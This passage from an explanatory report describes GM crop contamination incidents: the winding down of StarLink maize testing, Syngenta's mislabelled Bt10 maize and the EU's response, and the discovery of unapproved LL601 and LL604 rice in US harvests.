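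Seed of other varieties was harder to deal with, because some of it contained Cry9C by accident. In late December 2000, USDA advised seed companies to test every lot of hybrid seed and every parent line. The National Corn Growers Association (2001) told farmers about this advice and urged them to ask for proof of testing before they bought seed. The large companies agreed to destroy any seed that failed. In March 2001, USDA (2001) offered to buy affected seed from small companies that had no connection with Aventis, at an estimated cost of $15 million to $20 million.

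Gadsby expected this testing to leave fewer than one StarLink seed in 2,400. A bag of about 80,000 seeds, enough to sow two or three acres, could meet that limit and still contain about 33 StarLink seeds. Seed companies did not share their results with the EPA. Because later harvests rarely tested positive, the agency inferred that the seed was clean.

Volunteer plants were another possible source of StarLink. The growers' association recommended planting soybeans or oats on old StarLink fields, so that stray maize would be easy to see and destroy. Farmers who wanted to grow maize again could sow a herbicide-tolerant variety and spray the volunteers, but glufosinate would not work because StarLink carried a gene that protected it. Glyphosate would kill the volunteers, but using it meant planting glyphosate-tolerant maize, which the EU had not yet approved.

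### A four-year forecast

In October 2000 the Grocery Manufacturers of America estimated how long StarLink would take to leave the food system. The forecast, attached to Aventis CropScience's *Updated safety assessment in support of the pesticide petition* (2000), had six stages:

- **October 2001:** elevators clear the 1999 crop from the bottoms of their bins.
- **December 2001:** mills and factories turn the last of it into packaged food.
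- **December 2002:** those packages reach the end of a one-year shelf life.
- **July 2003:** frozen and other long-lasting products expire.
- **October 2003:** households use up what is in their pantries.
- **October 2004:** the 2000 crop, a year behind, has gone through the same stages.

In July 2001, the EPA similarly expected Cry9C to be essentially gone from grain in two to three years and from finished food in four to five. Its advisory panel agreed, but warned that traces of StarLink DNA might remain detectable for much longer.

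The test results broadly matched these forecasts. The share of grain testing positive fell from about 9.5% in spring and summer 2001 to 0.04% in the year to August 2005 and 0.01% in the year to September 2006. By then the database held more than 4 million tests on over 4 billion bushels. Positives were most common in summer, when elevators ship older maize, but the share of bushels that failed in July also fell, from 8.5% in 2001 to 0.01% in 2005. USDA's grain inspectors, who tested separately, had their last positive in April 2005. All these tests were of grain, so they cannot show whether StarLink disappeared from food in shops and homes on schedule.

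Petersen and Barraj deliberately made their 0.04% estimate high. They counted bushels rather than test strips because sites usually stopped testing a load after one positive strip but used all three on a clean load, so counting strips would have made StarLink look rarer than it was. They started with the rate for maize leaving elevators, 0.028%. At the EPA's suggestion, they then added the positives from maize arriving at elevators to the numerator but left the denominator unchanged.

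Positive results declined more slowly than the movement of grain would suggest. Petersen and Barraj assumed that 13.4% of each year's maize remained in storage the next year, which would cut the remaining StarLink more than sevenfold annually, to about 300 bushels by 2005. The share of grain testing positive fell only roughly fourfold a year between 2001 and 2004–05. The two measures need not match, because a single kernel can make a whole load test positive, and seed impurities or volunteer plants may have added a little new StarLink. A growing share of false positives could also explain the slower decline.

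### What a positive result meant

In 2004 the database recorded 341 positives in 871,410 tests. Even if all of them had been false, the strips would have given a false positive only about once in 2,500 tests. But most positives from a test this accurate can still be false when nearly all the samples are clean.

From March 2004, StarLink Logistics asked sites to send the liquid from positive samples to a USDA laboratory in Raleigh, North Carolina. The laboratory retested 56 samples with fresh strips, and 42 were negative. If the same proportion held for all 341 positives, about 256 would have been false positives, or roughly three in every 10,000 tests. The table applies that error rate to different levels of contamination, assuming that the strips catch every contaminated sample.

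| Samples that really contain StarLink | True positives per million tests | False positives per million tests | Chance that a positive is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 95,000 | 272 | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 | 77% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 300 | 3% |

A mill could therefore trust a positive result in 2001, but by 2004 a single positive was better treated as a reason to test again. The figures are rough, because sites chose whether to send in samples and, with only 56 samples, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 38%. The false-alarm rate must have fallen later, since only one result in 10,000 was positive at all in 2005–06.

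A negative retest does not prove that a sample was clean. The laboratory ran the more sensitive ELISA plate test on 23 of the 42 samples that had retested negative, and 17 still appeared to contain Cry9C. Those 17 averaged 7.6 parts per billion, below the 20 or so that a strip can detect. The eight confirmed samples given the plate test were all positive too. About a quarter of the field positives contained enough Cry9C to turn a second strip positive, but around 80% may have contained some, which matters because zero tolerance prohibits any amount.

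The plate test had its own problems at very low concentrations. In 2005 the Raleigh laboratory examined 1,132 samples from a USDA survey. All were negative on the strips, but 129, or 11.4%, were positive on the plates, averaging 0.26 parts per billion. For 56 of the 129, one portion of the sample was positive and the other negative. A GIPSA laboratory then retested 158 of the samples, including all 129 positives, without knowing the earlier results, and every one was negative.

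The EPA gave this retest considerable weight because it understood GIPSA's method to be more sensitive. But the only detection limit it reported for that method was 0.37 parts per billion, from work on single kernels. If that limit also applied to the survey samples, the retest would have missed many of the original readings even if they were correct. It should still have detected the highest ones, which reached 2.73 parts per billion.

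Old seed provides better evidence that the faint readings were false. The Raleigh laboratory tested 155 kernels from 31 breeding lines developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, long before StarLink existed. Sixteen kernels, about 10%, tested positive in at least one of two portions, but only one did so in both. One kernel measured 10.11 parts per billion in one portion and 0.33 in the other. GIPSA retested ten single-seed samples and found no StarLink. The plate test therefore gave positive results almost as often on maize that could not contain StarLink as on the 2005 grain.

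The EPA could not say why. One possibility was faulty or variable test materials. Another was that the antibodies reacted to a different protein, such as Cry1F, which some approved maize produces, though this could not explain the results from the old seed. A third was the bacterium that makes Cry9C, which lives naturally on plants and in grain dust. StarLink dust seemed less likely, because when GIPSA tumbled ordinary maize overnight with 1% StarLink and then removed the StarLink kernels, the plate test found nothing. The test detected residue only when the mixture contained 10% StarLink.

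### Why the EPA stopped the testing

By 2006, sites were running about 70,000 tests a month and finding about seven positives. At the 2000 price of $5 to $7 a strip, those tests would cost $350,000 to $490,000 a month. The EPA asked whether the testing still protected anyone, and StarLink Logistics had Exponent work out the answer.

For its model, Exponent sorted the maize supply into categories by test result and gave each a range of Cry9C concentrations. It then randomly combined these concentrations, tens of thousands of times, with the diets that 20,607 Americans had recorded over two days. Exponent estimated that in 2006, 99.9% of people ate less than 0.00747 micrograms of Cry9C a day, about the amount in one five-hundredth of a StarLink kernel. The EPA's deliberately high estimate for 2000 had been 57 micrograms a day.

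Exponent ran the model again without the loads that had failed a field test, to show the effect of diverting them. The model's estimate fell only to 0.007285 micrograms. The EPA concluded that further testing and diversion added no protection for public health.

The difference was too small for the model to measure reliably. Among Hispanic Americans, who eat more maize than average, estimated exposure was higher with diversion than without it (0.005955 versus 0.00589 micrograms). Removing contaminated grain cannot increase exposure, so this difference must come from random sampling or rounding. This supports the EPA's view that any benefit was tiny.

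The comparison also depended on the faint survey readings that GIPSA could not reproduce. Multiplying each category's share of the supply by its average concentration shows that these readings account for about 80% of the Cry9C in the 2005 model, and for over 90% once field positives fell to 0.01%. Test strips cannot detect such low amounts, so diversion could not remove them. If the readings were false, as the EPA suspected, diversion was removing most of the Cry9C actually present. The conclusion still holds in that case, because the total would have been even smaller, about two parts per trillion averaged over the whole supply.

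A more serious weakness is that population estimates can miss rare, heavily contaminated meals. The worst sample from 2004–05 contained 96 parts per billion of Cry9C. A person who ate 100 grams of cornmeal made entirely from such maize would take in nearly 10 micrograms, more than a thousand times the modelled figure. The EPA noted that the lowest doses known to cause reactions to major allergens such as peanut, milk and egg were between 10 and 100 micrograms per meal. The danger was remote, because mixing at elevators and mills would normally dilute such a load and nobody had found a person allergic to Cry9C, but testing could still catch loads like this.

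The EPA also compared exposure from all foods in 2006 with a benchmark from 2001, and the 2006 figure was about a sixth as large. EPA's *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein* had found no likely health concern in wet-milled foods and estimated that people ate at most 0.019 micrograms of Cry9C a day from them, which became the benchmark. However, this estimate assumed that starch came from maize containing 1.5% StarLink. The advisory panel had pointed out that if mills screened their grain, the figure would be about 0.0013 micrograms, less than half the 2006 estimate. The benchmark was also only an exposure the EPA had judged acceptable, not a proven safe dose. The comparison of exposure with and without diversion is the better argument, because it shows what the testing was still achieving.

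The EPA published a draft of its review in October 2007. Eight trade associations supported ending the tests and two anonymous commenters objected. One objector complained that nobody had examined mill workers who had breathed the dust. The EPA replied that their exposure had been low from the start, but it had no medical tests of the workers to cite. The EPA announced the final version on 25 April 2008 (EPA 2008), and the FDA withdrew its testing advice the same day. The government had decided that testing every load for StarLink was no longer worthwhile, but the EPA still did not make any amount of Cry9C legal in food.

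According to a bulletin from CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agricultural college, USDA's testing programme continued until 2010, and the last verified positive at an American mill was in 2003. Millers recorded 30 positive strip tests in 2004, so "verified" presumably excludes unconfirmed results. Once mills stopped checking every load, a lack of new reports became much weaker evidence that StarLink was gone.

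## Bt10 maize: four years of mislabelled seed

From 2001 to 2004, the Swiss company Syngenta unknowingly sold farmers Bt10, a maize that no country had approved for any use. The company believed the seed was Bt11, which US regulators had approved in 1996. American elevators and mills were checking their maize for StarLink during those years, but the StarLink test strips could not have caught Bt10. They react to the protein Cry9C, and Bt10 makes a different insecticidal protein, Cry1Ab.

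### Two events from the same gene

In the early 1990s Northrup King, a seed company that later became part of Syngenta, produced several events from the same genetic material, including Bt10 and Bt11, according to EPA's December 2006 *Consent Agreement* with Syngenta. Both make the proteins Cry1Ab, which protects maize against the European corn borer, and PAT, which protects it against the weedkiller glufosinate. Syngenta said it had tested both and sought approval for Bt11 because it performed better, as the campaign group PANNA reported in *Public In the Dark as Illegal GE Corn Enters Food Supply*. Bt10 remained in the company's breeding stock.

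Syngenta compared Bt10 and Bt11 to two compact discs with the same songs in a different order. But Bt10 also had a gene that Bt11 lacks, which makes bacteria resistant to ampicillin, a common antibiotic. Developers often use such genes as markers while making a GM plant and remove them before selling it.

The other differences were smaller. The inserted DNA is on chromosome 1 in Bt10 and on chromosome 8 in Bt11. The sequence that both events share differs by three DNA letters, none of them in the parts that code for the two proteins. These details come from Syngenta's reports to the EPA, which critics analysed in a dossier from the campaign group Third World Network, *Bt10 Is Not the Same as Bt11* (2005).

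The marker gene caused concern because it might pass from maize into bacteria and make infections harder to treat. Regulators considered this risk very small, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had advised in 2004 that ampicillin-resistance genes should be used only in field trials, not in crops on sale. Syngenta replied that the gene was inactive in Bt10 plants, but this only partly answered the concern, because a gene that is inactive in maize might still work in a bacterium.

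Jack Heinemann, a geneticist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, read two of Syngenta's reports and thought they did not show that Bt10 and Bt11 were equivalent. Images from an antibody test suggested that Bt10 contained more PAT than Bt11, though he acknowledged that they did not prove this. The reports included no feeding studies and no analysis of the plant's overall composition. EFSA concluded in June 2005 that the two proteins were identical in both and that the traces reaching Europe were unlikely to cause harm. But it could not complete a full risk assessment because Syngenta, which had apparently never meant to market Bt10, did not supply enough data, and EFSA could not verify the data it did receive.

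### How the mistake went unnoticed

GAO attributes the mislabelling to misidentified seed. Once breeders had mistaken a Bt10 plant for Bt11, the hybrids they bred from it could inherit Bt10 but be labelled Bt11. Ordinary checks then seemed to confirm the label, because the plants looked the same and a strip or plate test for Cry1Ab would be positive for both. Only PCR could distinguish them, as a testing firm explained in FoodNavigator's *Testing device for unapproved GM seed* (2005).

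An event-specific PCR test for Bt11 would have exposed a bag of pure Bt10 by coming back negative. It would have been little use on a mixed cargo, which could test positive for Bt11 and still contain Bt10.

Accounts of the discovery differ. Syngenta (2005) announced that it had found Bt10 itself during "advanced testing", and told reporters that the mistake had emerged when it changed its quality control. But *US launches probe into sales of unapproved transgenic corn* (Macilwain, 2005), the *Nature* article that broke the story, reported that one of Syngenta's seed manufacturers had tried to use the seed in breeding experiments and told the company that it was not Bt11. GAO also credits third-party testing. These accounts are compatible if the manufacturer first reported the problem and Syngenta's DNA tests then identified the event. None of them credits a regulator or routine grain inspection.

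Syngenta found Bt10 in five breeding lines, three of which it had used between 2001 and 2004. According to its statement of 8 April 2005, the seed was enough to plant 37,000 acres (15,000 hectares) over the four years, or about 0.01% of the US maize area. StarLink had covered more than nine times as much land in 2000 alone. Syngenta described the three lines as mainly for pre-commercial development, but the EPA later counted 1,037 occasions on which the company had sold or distributed Bt10 between February 2002 and June 2004.

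### Three months without public notice

Syngenta first told the EPA about the problem in a letter dated 15 December 2004. The company described small plantings in 2002, 2003 and 2004 but did not yet name the event. On 7 January 2005 it reported that two breeding lines contained Bt10 and listed everywhere it knew affected maize was growing. On 31 January it reported three more lines. The EPA received the sales records on 7 March and the import and export records three days later.

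The public learned of Bt10 when *Nature* published its article on 22 March. The US government informed the European Commission the same day, 97 days after Syngenta's letter. *Nature* had been making enquiries by 14 March, when the EPA sent it a statement. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the coming article prompted the official notice.

Syngenta and USDA said they had not publicised the matter "because of the ongoing investigation", according to an Associated Press report, Elias's *Tons of experimental biotech corn inadvertently sent to farmers* (2005). The agencies had also concluded that Bt10 was safe. Macilwain reported that regulators and the company had discussed for months how and when to release the information. White House officials had joined the talks, partly because the United States was in a trade dispute with the EU over whether European rules for tracing GM crops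 were scientifically necessary.

An investigation can be a reason to withhold details from the public, but it does not explain why the agencies failed to warn importing governments in confidence while exporters were still shipping maize that might contain Bt10. Kendall Lamkey, who headed Iowa State University's plant-breeding centre, did not see Bt10 itself as a major issue but found the secrecy alarming, according to a press report copied in GMWatch's *Experts concern and alarm at US secrecy over unapproved seed in food*.

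The first announcements also left out the marker gene. Syngenta's head of regulatory affairs had told *Nature* that Bt10 and Bt11 were "physically identical". A week later *Nature* revealed the gene in a second article, reproduced in Third World Network's *Unapproved GM Corn Has Antibiotic-Resistance Gene* (2005). A company spokeswoman said Syngenta had not mentioned it because "it wasn't relevant to the health and safety discussion". The EPA declined to say what it had known. A British advisory committee had publicly noted the gene in 2003, when it used Bt10 as a comparison to show that Bt11 contained no marker genes.

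Syngenta officially told the Commission about the marker gene on 31 March. The next day the Commission said in a statement that it "deplores" the import of a GM crop that neither the EU nor any other country had authorised (Times Higher Education, *Commission seeks clarification on Bt10 from US authorities and Syngenta*, 2005). It also complained that the US authorities had vouched for Bt10's safety without mentioning the gene.

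### A ban before a validated test

The Commission had no way to detect Bt10. On 1 April it said it had asked Syngenta for a description of the event's DNA, a specific detection method and reference material, and that the company had promised the information for the following week. On 8 April a Commission spokesman said it had "regrettably not received" any, according to Swissinfo's *US authorities fine Syngenta over Bt10*. American regulators were poorly placed to help. GAO later found that USDA also relied on developers to provide test methods and samples voluntarily, because its regulations did not require them to.

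For a month after the American warning, European importers were legally responsible for keeping out Bt10, although they had no validated way to detect it. The US authorities could not guarantee that shipments were free of it either, because the American trade did not keep the relevant products separate or traceable.

EU member states agreed on emergency measures on 15 April, and the European Commission adopted them three days later. The *Commission Decision of 18 April 2005 on emergency measures* covered two animal feeds: corn gluten feed, a by-product of wet milling, and brewers' grain, which is left over from brewing. According to the US authorities, these were the only GM maize products the United States was exporting to the EU.

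An importer could put a consignment on the market only if it came with an original report from an accredited laboratory. The report had to show, by a validated event-specific test, that the consignment contained no Bt10. If a trader split the consignment, each part needed a certified copy of the report. An importer who lacked a report had to have the feed tested and hold it until the result arrived, and importers had to bear the costs. National authorities were to sample feed already on the market and report any positive result through the EU's food alert system.

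The US Agriculture Secretary, Mike Johanns, had argued a week earlier that sanctions "would not be justified" because Bt10 threatened neither health nor crops (Reuters' *EU should not punish US in biotech corn case*, 2005). BioWorld reported that American officials then accused the EU of overreacting. The two sides applied different standards. The American agencies asked whether Bt10 was likely to cause harm, and concluded from its similarity to Bt11 that it was not. EU law requires a developer to show that a GM food or feed is safe before selling it, and nobody had supplied the data needed to show this for Bt10.

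When the Commission adopted the decision, its reference laboratory had not yet validated any test. GeneScan, a commercial testing company, had developed one, and Syngenta had supplied the Bt10 DNA. The reference laboratory checked the test on 21 and 22 April. The test copied a 130-letter DNA fragment found only in Bt10, but it also copied longer fragments from other GM maize and even ordinary maize. The laboratory approved the test for use but said it needed improvement.

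Mae-Wan Ho and Joe Cummins of the Institute of Science in Society, a group critical of genetic modification, called this version flawed in an article in the Third World Network dossier. They complained that nobody had explained the extra fragments, and that Syngenta's website named GeneScan as the only private laboratory qualified to run the test. An analyst could distinguish the extra fragments from the Bt10 fragment by their length, so they did not make the test useless. The complaint about GeneScan was stronger, because importers had to rely on the company that had made the mistake, and the laboratory it had chosen, for the method and reference DNA.

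GeneScan supplied an improved version of the test in June. *Report on the In-House Validation* (Mazzara, Foti and colleagues, 2005) describes how the reference laboratory evaluated it in July. This version copies a different DNA fragment, 117 letters long. The laboratory tried it on Bt10, eleven other GM maize events including Bt11 and StarLink, a GM soybean, a GM sugar beet and eight conventional maize lines. Only Bt10 produced the fragment.

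To find the limit of detection, the laboratory reduced the amount of Bt10 DNA until each reaction contained only four copies of the maize genome. The test still detected it in 20 of 21 attempts, just above the required 95%. One copy of the genome weighs about 2.72 picograms (trillionths of a gram), so four copies make up 0.022% of the 50 nanograms of DNA in a standard reaction. The test also detected Bt10 in all 21 attempts when it made up 0.1% of a mixture with Bt11, which was important because real cargoes could easily contain both. An analyst can confirm a positive result by adding an enzyme that cuts the Bt10 fragment into two pieces, 40 and 77 letters long.

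### What reached Europe, and when the checks ended

The Commission said on 1 April that an estimated 1,000 tonnes of Bt10 food and feed products might have entered the EU since 2001. This figure was probably calculated rather than measured. The trade journal AJOT put EU imports of American corn gluten feed at 3.5 million tonnes a year. If Bt10 made up 0.01% of that, four years of imports would have contained about 1,400 tonnes, which is close to the Commission's figure. Such an estimate counts only the Bt10 itself, and the amount of feed containing traces of it could have been far larger.

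Up to 10 kilograms of Bt10 seed may also have gone to Spain and France under the name Bt11 for research. According to the Commission, none of the resulting material survived.

Once testing began, Japan found Bt10 in American shipments, but the EU recorded only one case, a cargo of feed bound for Ireland that had left the United States before its test results were ready. The importer reported the contamination on 24 May 2005, before the ship arrived, and the feed never reached the market.

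The Commission reviewed the certification rule in October 2005 and March 2006 and kept it both times. Inf'OGM (2007), a French news service on GM crops, reported that member states voted on 16 January 2007 to end it. The Commission formally repealed it on 7 March but asked national authorities to continue random tests for another six months.

The *Commission Decision of 7 March 2007 repealing Decision 2005/317/EC* gives three main reasons: no sample in the United States had tested positive since early November 2005, member states had found no Bt10 apart from the Irish shipment, and Syngenta had taken steps, with USDA's involvement, to keep Bt10 out of its breeding stock and commercial seed.

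The American results came from Syngenta, although it had used the validated method. They also could not rule out very faint traces, because Bt10's average share of the maize area, about 0.01%, was half the lowest concentration at which the reference laboratory had tried the test. Syngenta's withdrawal of the affected seed lines was more persuasive. Farmers buy new Bt maize seed every year, so after the withdrawal there was little to replenish the Bt10 in the grain supply.

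### The two fines

USDA settled with Syngenta on 24 March 2005, two days after the story broke, but the $375,000 fine did not become public until 8 April. *Noncompliance History*, by APHIS, the USDA agency that regulates GM plants, records that the fine was for planting Bt10 and moving it between states without permits. Syngenta also had to sponsor a training conference for other developers on preventing mix-ups in breeding programmes and dealing with accidental releases.

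The second fine came in December 2006 and was for distributing an unregistered pesticide, since the EPA regulates Cry1Ab as one. EPA (2006) stressed that this was illegal even though the government had found no health or environmental concerns. The agency counted 1,053 violations:

- 1,037 sales or distributions within the United States
- seven imports, each of which counted twice, once as illegal distribution and once because Syngenta had not filed the required notice of arrival
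- two exports without a signed statement that the foreign buyer knew the product was unregistered

The maximum penalty was $6,071,500. The EPA reduced it by 75%, to $1,517,875, because Syngenta had reported the violations voluntarily. Syngenta neither admitted nor denied the agency's findings.

Neither fine was for the delay in telling the public and importing countries. Although the EU had made importers liable for the cost of testing exports, AJOT reported that Syngenta set aside about $50 million for the tests in 2006, some 26 times the two fines combined.

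## LL601 rice: an abandoned field trial found in the harvest five years later

Nobody had ever sold LL601 rice, whereas Syngenta had sold Bt10 as seed under the wrong name. AgrEvo and then Aventis CropScience, the companies behind StarLink, grew LL601 in field trials from 1998 to 2001 and then dropped it. Bayer bought Aventis CropScience in 2002. In 2006, traces of LL601 turned up in American long-grain rice.

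LL stands for LibertyLink, Bayer's trade name for crops that survive glufosinate, a weedkiller sold as Liberty. Glufosinate kills ordinary rice along with the weeds, but LL601 survives because, like Bt10 maize, it makes the protein PAT. Its developers hoped to control red rice, a related weed that infests fields in the southern United States.

USDA had cleared two similar events, LL06 and LL62, in 1999. According to APHIS's *Response to comments*, published with an environmental assessment of LL601, the company was developing LL601 as a backup for LL62 and never sought approval for it. It did not market the two approved events either. *Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006), a legal briefing from the University of Illinois, explains that growers had no interest in rice they could not sell in Japan or the EU. So in early 2006 there was no GM rice on the American market, and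 little reason to test for it.

### From the first trace to the announcement

In January 2006 Riceland Foods, the largest US rice cooperative, learned that rice from the 2005 harvest contained traces of GM material. The news came from a customer, according to Kim's *미국, 유전자변형 쌀 조사결과 발표*, a Korean summary of USDA's later investigation report. Riceland assumed the traces were fragments of GM maize or soybeans left behind in shared transport, which was reasonable because both crops were mostly GM. A genetics laboratory had too little material to determine its origin.

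Riceland collected more samples in May, and a significant number contained Bayer's trait. Riceland alerted Bayer in June, and Bayer identified the event as LL601. On 31 July Bayer told USDA and the FDA, which announced the discovery on 18 August.

A quick protein test would probably not have shortened the search. LL601 grain contains only about 120 parts per billion of PAT. The StarLink strips needed about 20 parts per billion of Cry9C to react, so a PAT strip with the same limit would have reacted only if at least roughly one grain in six was LL601. Even so, Greenpeace's *Bayer CropScience contaminates our rice* (2007) reasonably complained that nobody had explained the delays. Four months passed between the first report and Riceland's wider sampling.

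The last step took 18 days, compared with the 97 days the US government took to tell the EU about Bt10. The agencies used those 18 days to review Bayer's safety data, and the FDA found no food safety concern. Endres and Gardner report that USDA also approved a detection method before the announcement, but a USDA fact sheet describes the validation as still under way. Bayer had arranged for several private laboratories to run the test.

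### Closed ports and different limits

Japan immediately banned American long-grain rice, and in September it extended its testing to short- and medium-grain varieties. In August the EU adopted emergency measures that required tests and certificates for American rice. Importers had to destroy any consignment containing LL601 or send it back.

The EU had imposed a similar certificate rule for Bt10, but maize exporters kept most of their trade. For rice, GAO found that European ports turned away numerous shipments, which in effect ended a trade that had accounted for as much as 10% of US long-grain exports. The EU had bought 198,000 tons of American long-grain rice in 2005, worth $67 million, according to Center for Food Safety's *USDA Report on Biotech Rice Reaffirms Agency's Do Nothing Approach*.

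A cargo could pass a test in America and fail another in Europe. According to a news report reproduced in GMWatch's *Industry still trying to purge GM rice strains*, the American industry asked the EU to accept tests at the port of origin, so that exporters would know the result before a ship sailed, and suggested a minimum tolerance for traces of GM material.

Some other importers did set a tolerance. A list from the rice growers' lawsuit, reproduced by Greenpeace, gives testing limits of 0.01% for Japan, 0.5% for Canada and 1% for Iraq, while Haiti and Honduras kept buying as before. To have a 99% chance of detecting contamination in a lot exactly at the limit, an inspector must test about 46,000 grains for Japan, 920 for Canada and 460 for Iraq.

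### An investigation without the early seed

USDA opened its investigation on 1 August 2006 and announced the results 14 months later. USDA (2007) reported that its staff spent more than 8,500 hours on the investigation and visited over 45 locations in 11 states and Puerto Rico. Officials tested 396 samples from 57 rice varieties harvested between 2002 and 2006. They found LL601 in only one variety, a long-grain rice called Cheniere.

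Louisiana State University (LSU) had already found LL601 in Cheniere's foundation seed, the small, carefully kept stock from which growers multiply all commercial seed of a variety. LSU AgCenter (2006), the university's agricultural centre, announced on 31 August that foundation seed from 2003 contained a trace of LL601, while seed from 2005 appeared clean. USDA collected seven samples of 2003 Cheniere, all from LSU, and all tested positive. This explains how LL601 could reach farms in several states without anyone knowingly planting it, but not how it got into the foundation seed.

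The developers had inserted the gene into another variety, Cocodrie, so investigators looked for places where LL601 and Cheniere could have mixed. They checked all 44 sites where LL601 had been on trial. At LSU's Rice Research Station in Crowley, Louisiana, which worked under contract to the developer, researchers had grown both in the same three seasons. Kim gives the distances between the plots:

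- **1999:** 210 feet (64 metres)
- **2000:** 3,000 feet (914 metres)
- **2001:** 165 feet (50 metres)

Even 165 feet is a long way for rice pollen to travel. A rice flower opens for about an hour and usually fertilises itself, and the pollen lives for ten minutes at most. American certification standards require only 10 to 50 feet between foundation seed and other rice, depending on the sowing method. The station's director, Steve Linscombe, said his staff had kept the plots further apart than the research protocols required. Cross-pollination was therefore unlikely, but a single cross would have been enough, because breeders would then have multiplied the resulting seed.

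Endres and Gardner suggested several other routes. Workers might have accidentally mixed grains during seed processing, birds or floodwater might have carried them, or volunteer plants might have grown from seed left by an earlier trial. Volunteers seem the least likely of these, because Cheniere never grew where LL601 had grown.

Early seed samples could have shown when LL601 first appeared in Cheniere, and so which season to examine. But nobody had kept any Cheniere seed from 1999 to 2002. Breeders do not usually store rice seed for more than two years. Some of the relevant records were also missing, and USDA could not establish the cause of the contamination.

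It took no action against Bayer, saying that it lacked the evidence to reach a definitive finding. According to Kim, investigators found seven breaches of the field-trial rules, but these dated from 2000 to 2002 and were past the five-year limit for legal action. Any breach after July 2001 would still have been within the limit when the investigation began, so time may have run out on some of them during the investigation. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, called the lack of action shameful. The penalty would probably have been modest, since the largest fine that GAO mentions under USDA's statute is $500,000, compared with the $750 million settlement that Bayer later reached with farmers.

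USDA said it was considering rules that would require developers to keep records for longer and would widen the gaps between GM trials and plots where breeders produce seed. Congress went further in the 2008 Farm Bill, which directed the department to act on the lessons of the investigation, including by improving records and access to genetic samples from developers.

### LL604, a second event in a second variety

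Before the investigation ended, testing found another abandoned genetically modified rice. Farm Progress' *LibertyLink trait discovered in lab tests of Clearfield 131* reports that the Arkansas State Plant Board had ordered tests of all rice seed in the state for LibertyLink traits at a level of 0.01%. In December 2006 the board told USDA that Clearfield 131, a popular long-grain variety sold under licence from BASF, had tested positive. More than 30% of the samples contained the trait. Breeders had developed Clearfield rice to tolerate a different weedkiller through mutation, without inserting foreign genes.

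LSU had tested Clearfield 131 in August and reported it free of LL601, which was probably correct. LSU was looking for LL601, while Arkansas screened for LibertyLink traits in general and so could detect a related event.

USDA first announced that Clearfield 131 contained traces of an event already legal in the United States, and Arkansas farmers could still plant seed that had tested clean. Then BASF and Horizon Ag, the company that marketed the variety, reported results that pointed to an unapproved event. On 4 March 2007 USDA began sending distributors emergency notices to stop them from selling the seed, according to Farm Progress' *USDA issues hold on CL 131 rice*. Later that month USDA identified the event as LL604, which Bayer's predecessors had also developed in Cocodrie and tested at Crowley.

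The ban covered registered and certified Clearfield 131 seed from 2005, 2006 and 2007. Farmers who had already sown it could kill the plants with a herbicide or destroy them mechanically (ISAAA's *Updates Regarding Clearfield 131 Long-Grain Rice Seed*, 2007). The policy stopped LL604 from multiplying, but nobody had to throw away food. USDA let mills go on processing Clearfield 131 grain from earlier harvests because the FDA saw no safety concern in the traces of LL604 (FoodNavigator-USA's *USDA identifies rice in latest GM contamination*, 2007).

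How LL604 got into Clearfield 131 was as unclear as how LL601 got into Cheniere. Both LL604 and Clearfield 131 had been grown at Crowley, but never at the same time or on the same ground, so USDA thought direct cross-pollination was probably not the cause. Some of LSU's Clearfield 131 seed contained LL62 but no detectable LL604. The investigators suspected that rice containing both LL62 and LL604 had become mixed with Clearfield 131, leaving too little LL604 for the test to detect.

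Cheniere also appears to have picked up two LibertyLink events, LL601 and LL62, since USDA (2006) had found traces of LL62 in a separate sample of 2003 Cheniere. Two separate crosses over such distances would be a considerable coincidence. Careless handling of seed from several trials could explain both, though no surviving sample proves it.

### Cleaning the crop through its seed

Whereas the StarLink removal had relied on years of grain testing, the rice industry concentrated on seed. The USA Rice Federation, the industry's trade body, drew up a plan for the 2007 season with four main measures:

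- seed companies would sell no Cheniere seed
- laboratories would test all certified rice seed before planting
- farmers delivering rice would show a certificate that their seed contained no LibertyLink traits
- the first buyer would test deliveries at random

Ordinary seed inspection would not have been strict enough. US standards allow foundation seed to contain 0.05% of other varieties and certified seed to contain 0.2%. A bag of certified seed could therefore meet the purity standard with 20 times as much LL601 as Japan accepted in a cargo. The 0.01% test in Arkansas could detect such seed. USDA's investigators had used tests whose detection limits ranged from 0.01% to 0.06%, depending on sample size, so a variety they had cleared might still have failed in Arkansas.

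Checks on delivery covered farmers who did not buy certified seed. Unlike most maize farmers, some rice farmers save their own seed or buy it from a neighbour. Without those checks, old Cheniere seed could have gone on producing LL601 unnoticed.

Biology also helped, because glufosinate resistance benefits a plant only if someone sprays glufosinate, and nobody used it on rice. Stray LL601 plants, or red rice that had crossed with them, would therefore have had no advantage over neighbouring plants.

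The plan hurt Arkansas farmers. Greenpeace reported that they did not have enough rice seed, and that many destroyed crops they had already sown while others switched to maize or soybeans.

On 5 October 2007 the USA Rice Federation (2007) said tests of the new southern crop up to 30 September showed an "overwhelming absence" of LibertyLink traits. It gave no percentages, and the wording suggests that a few samples were still positive. The head of its growers' group said the results had exceeded expectations for the first year.

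Canada had already relaxed its controls. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Update on Importer Restrictions regarding LLRICE601* (2007) announced on 21 September that the agency had suspended its monitoring and ended its border alert. Since October 2006 it had found no LL601 "at reporting levels" in any sample of American long-grain rice. The agency also cited the seed plan as a reason. Most of the samples must have come from harvests before that plan took effect, so they are poor evidence that it had worked. Canada's 0.5% limit, 50 times Japan's, is a more likely explanation of why the agency found none. The agency still advised importers to keep testing until the end of the 2007 harvest.

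Stricter markets took longer to accept American rice again. Sweden was still finding LL601 in long-grain rice in 2007, according to Greenpeace's *GM Contamination Register Report 2007*. A news report copied in GMWatch's *Probe into tainted rice ends* said that in October 2007 some countries were accepting American rice with extra tests, but the EU and Russia were not.

### Approval after the escape

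Bayer also tried to solve the problem by making LL601 legal. Its application to USDA, Scott's *LLRICE601 USDA Extension Petition* (2006), is dated 17 August, the day before the public learned of the escape. USDA granted the request on 24 November 2006.

The company used a shortened procedure called an extension, in which the developer shows that a GM plant is similar to a GM event that USDA has already cleared and raises no new issues. In a full application, the developer compares the plant with its unmodified parent. USDA had used the extension procedure 14 times since 1994.

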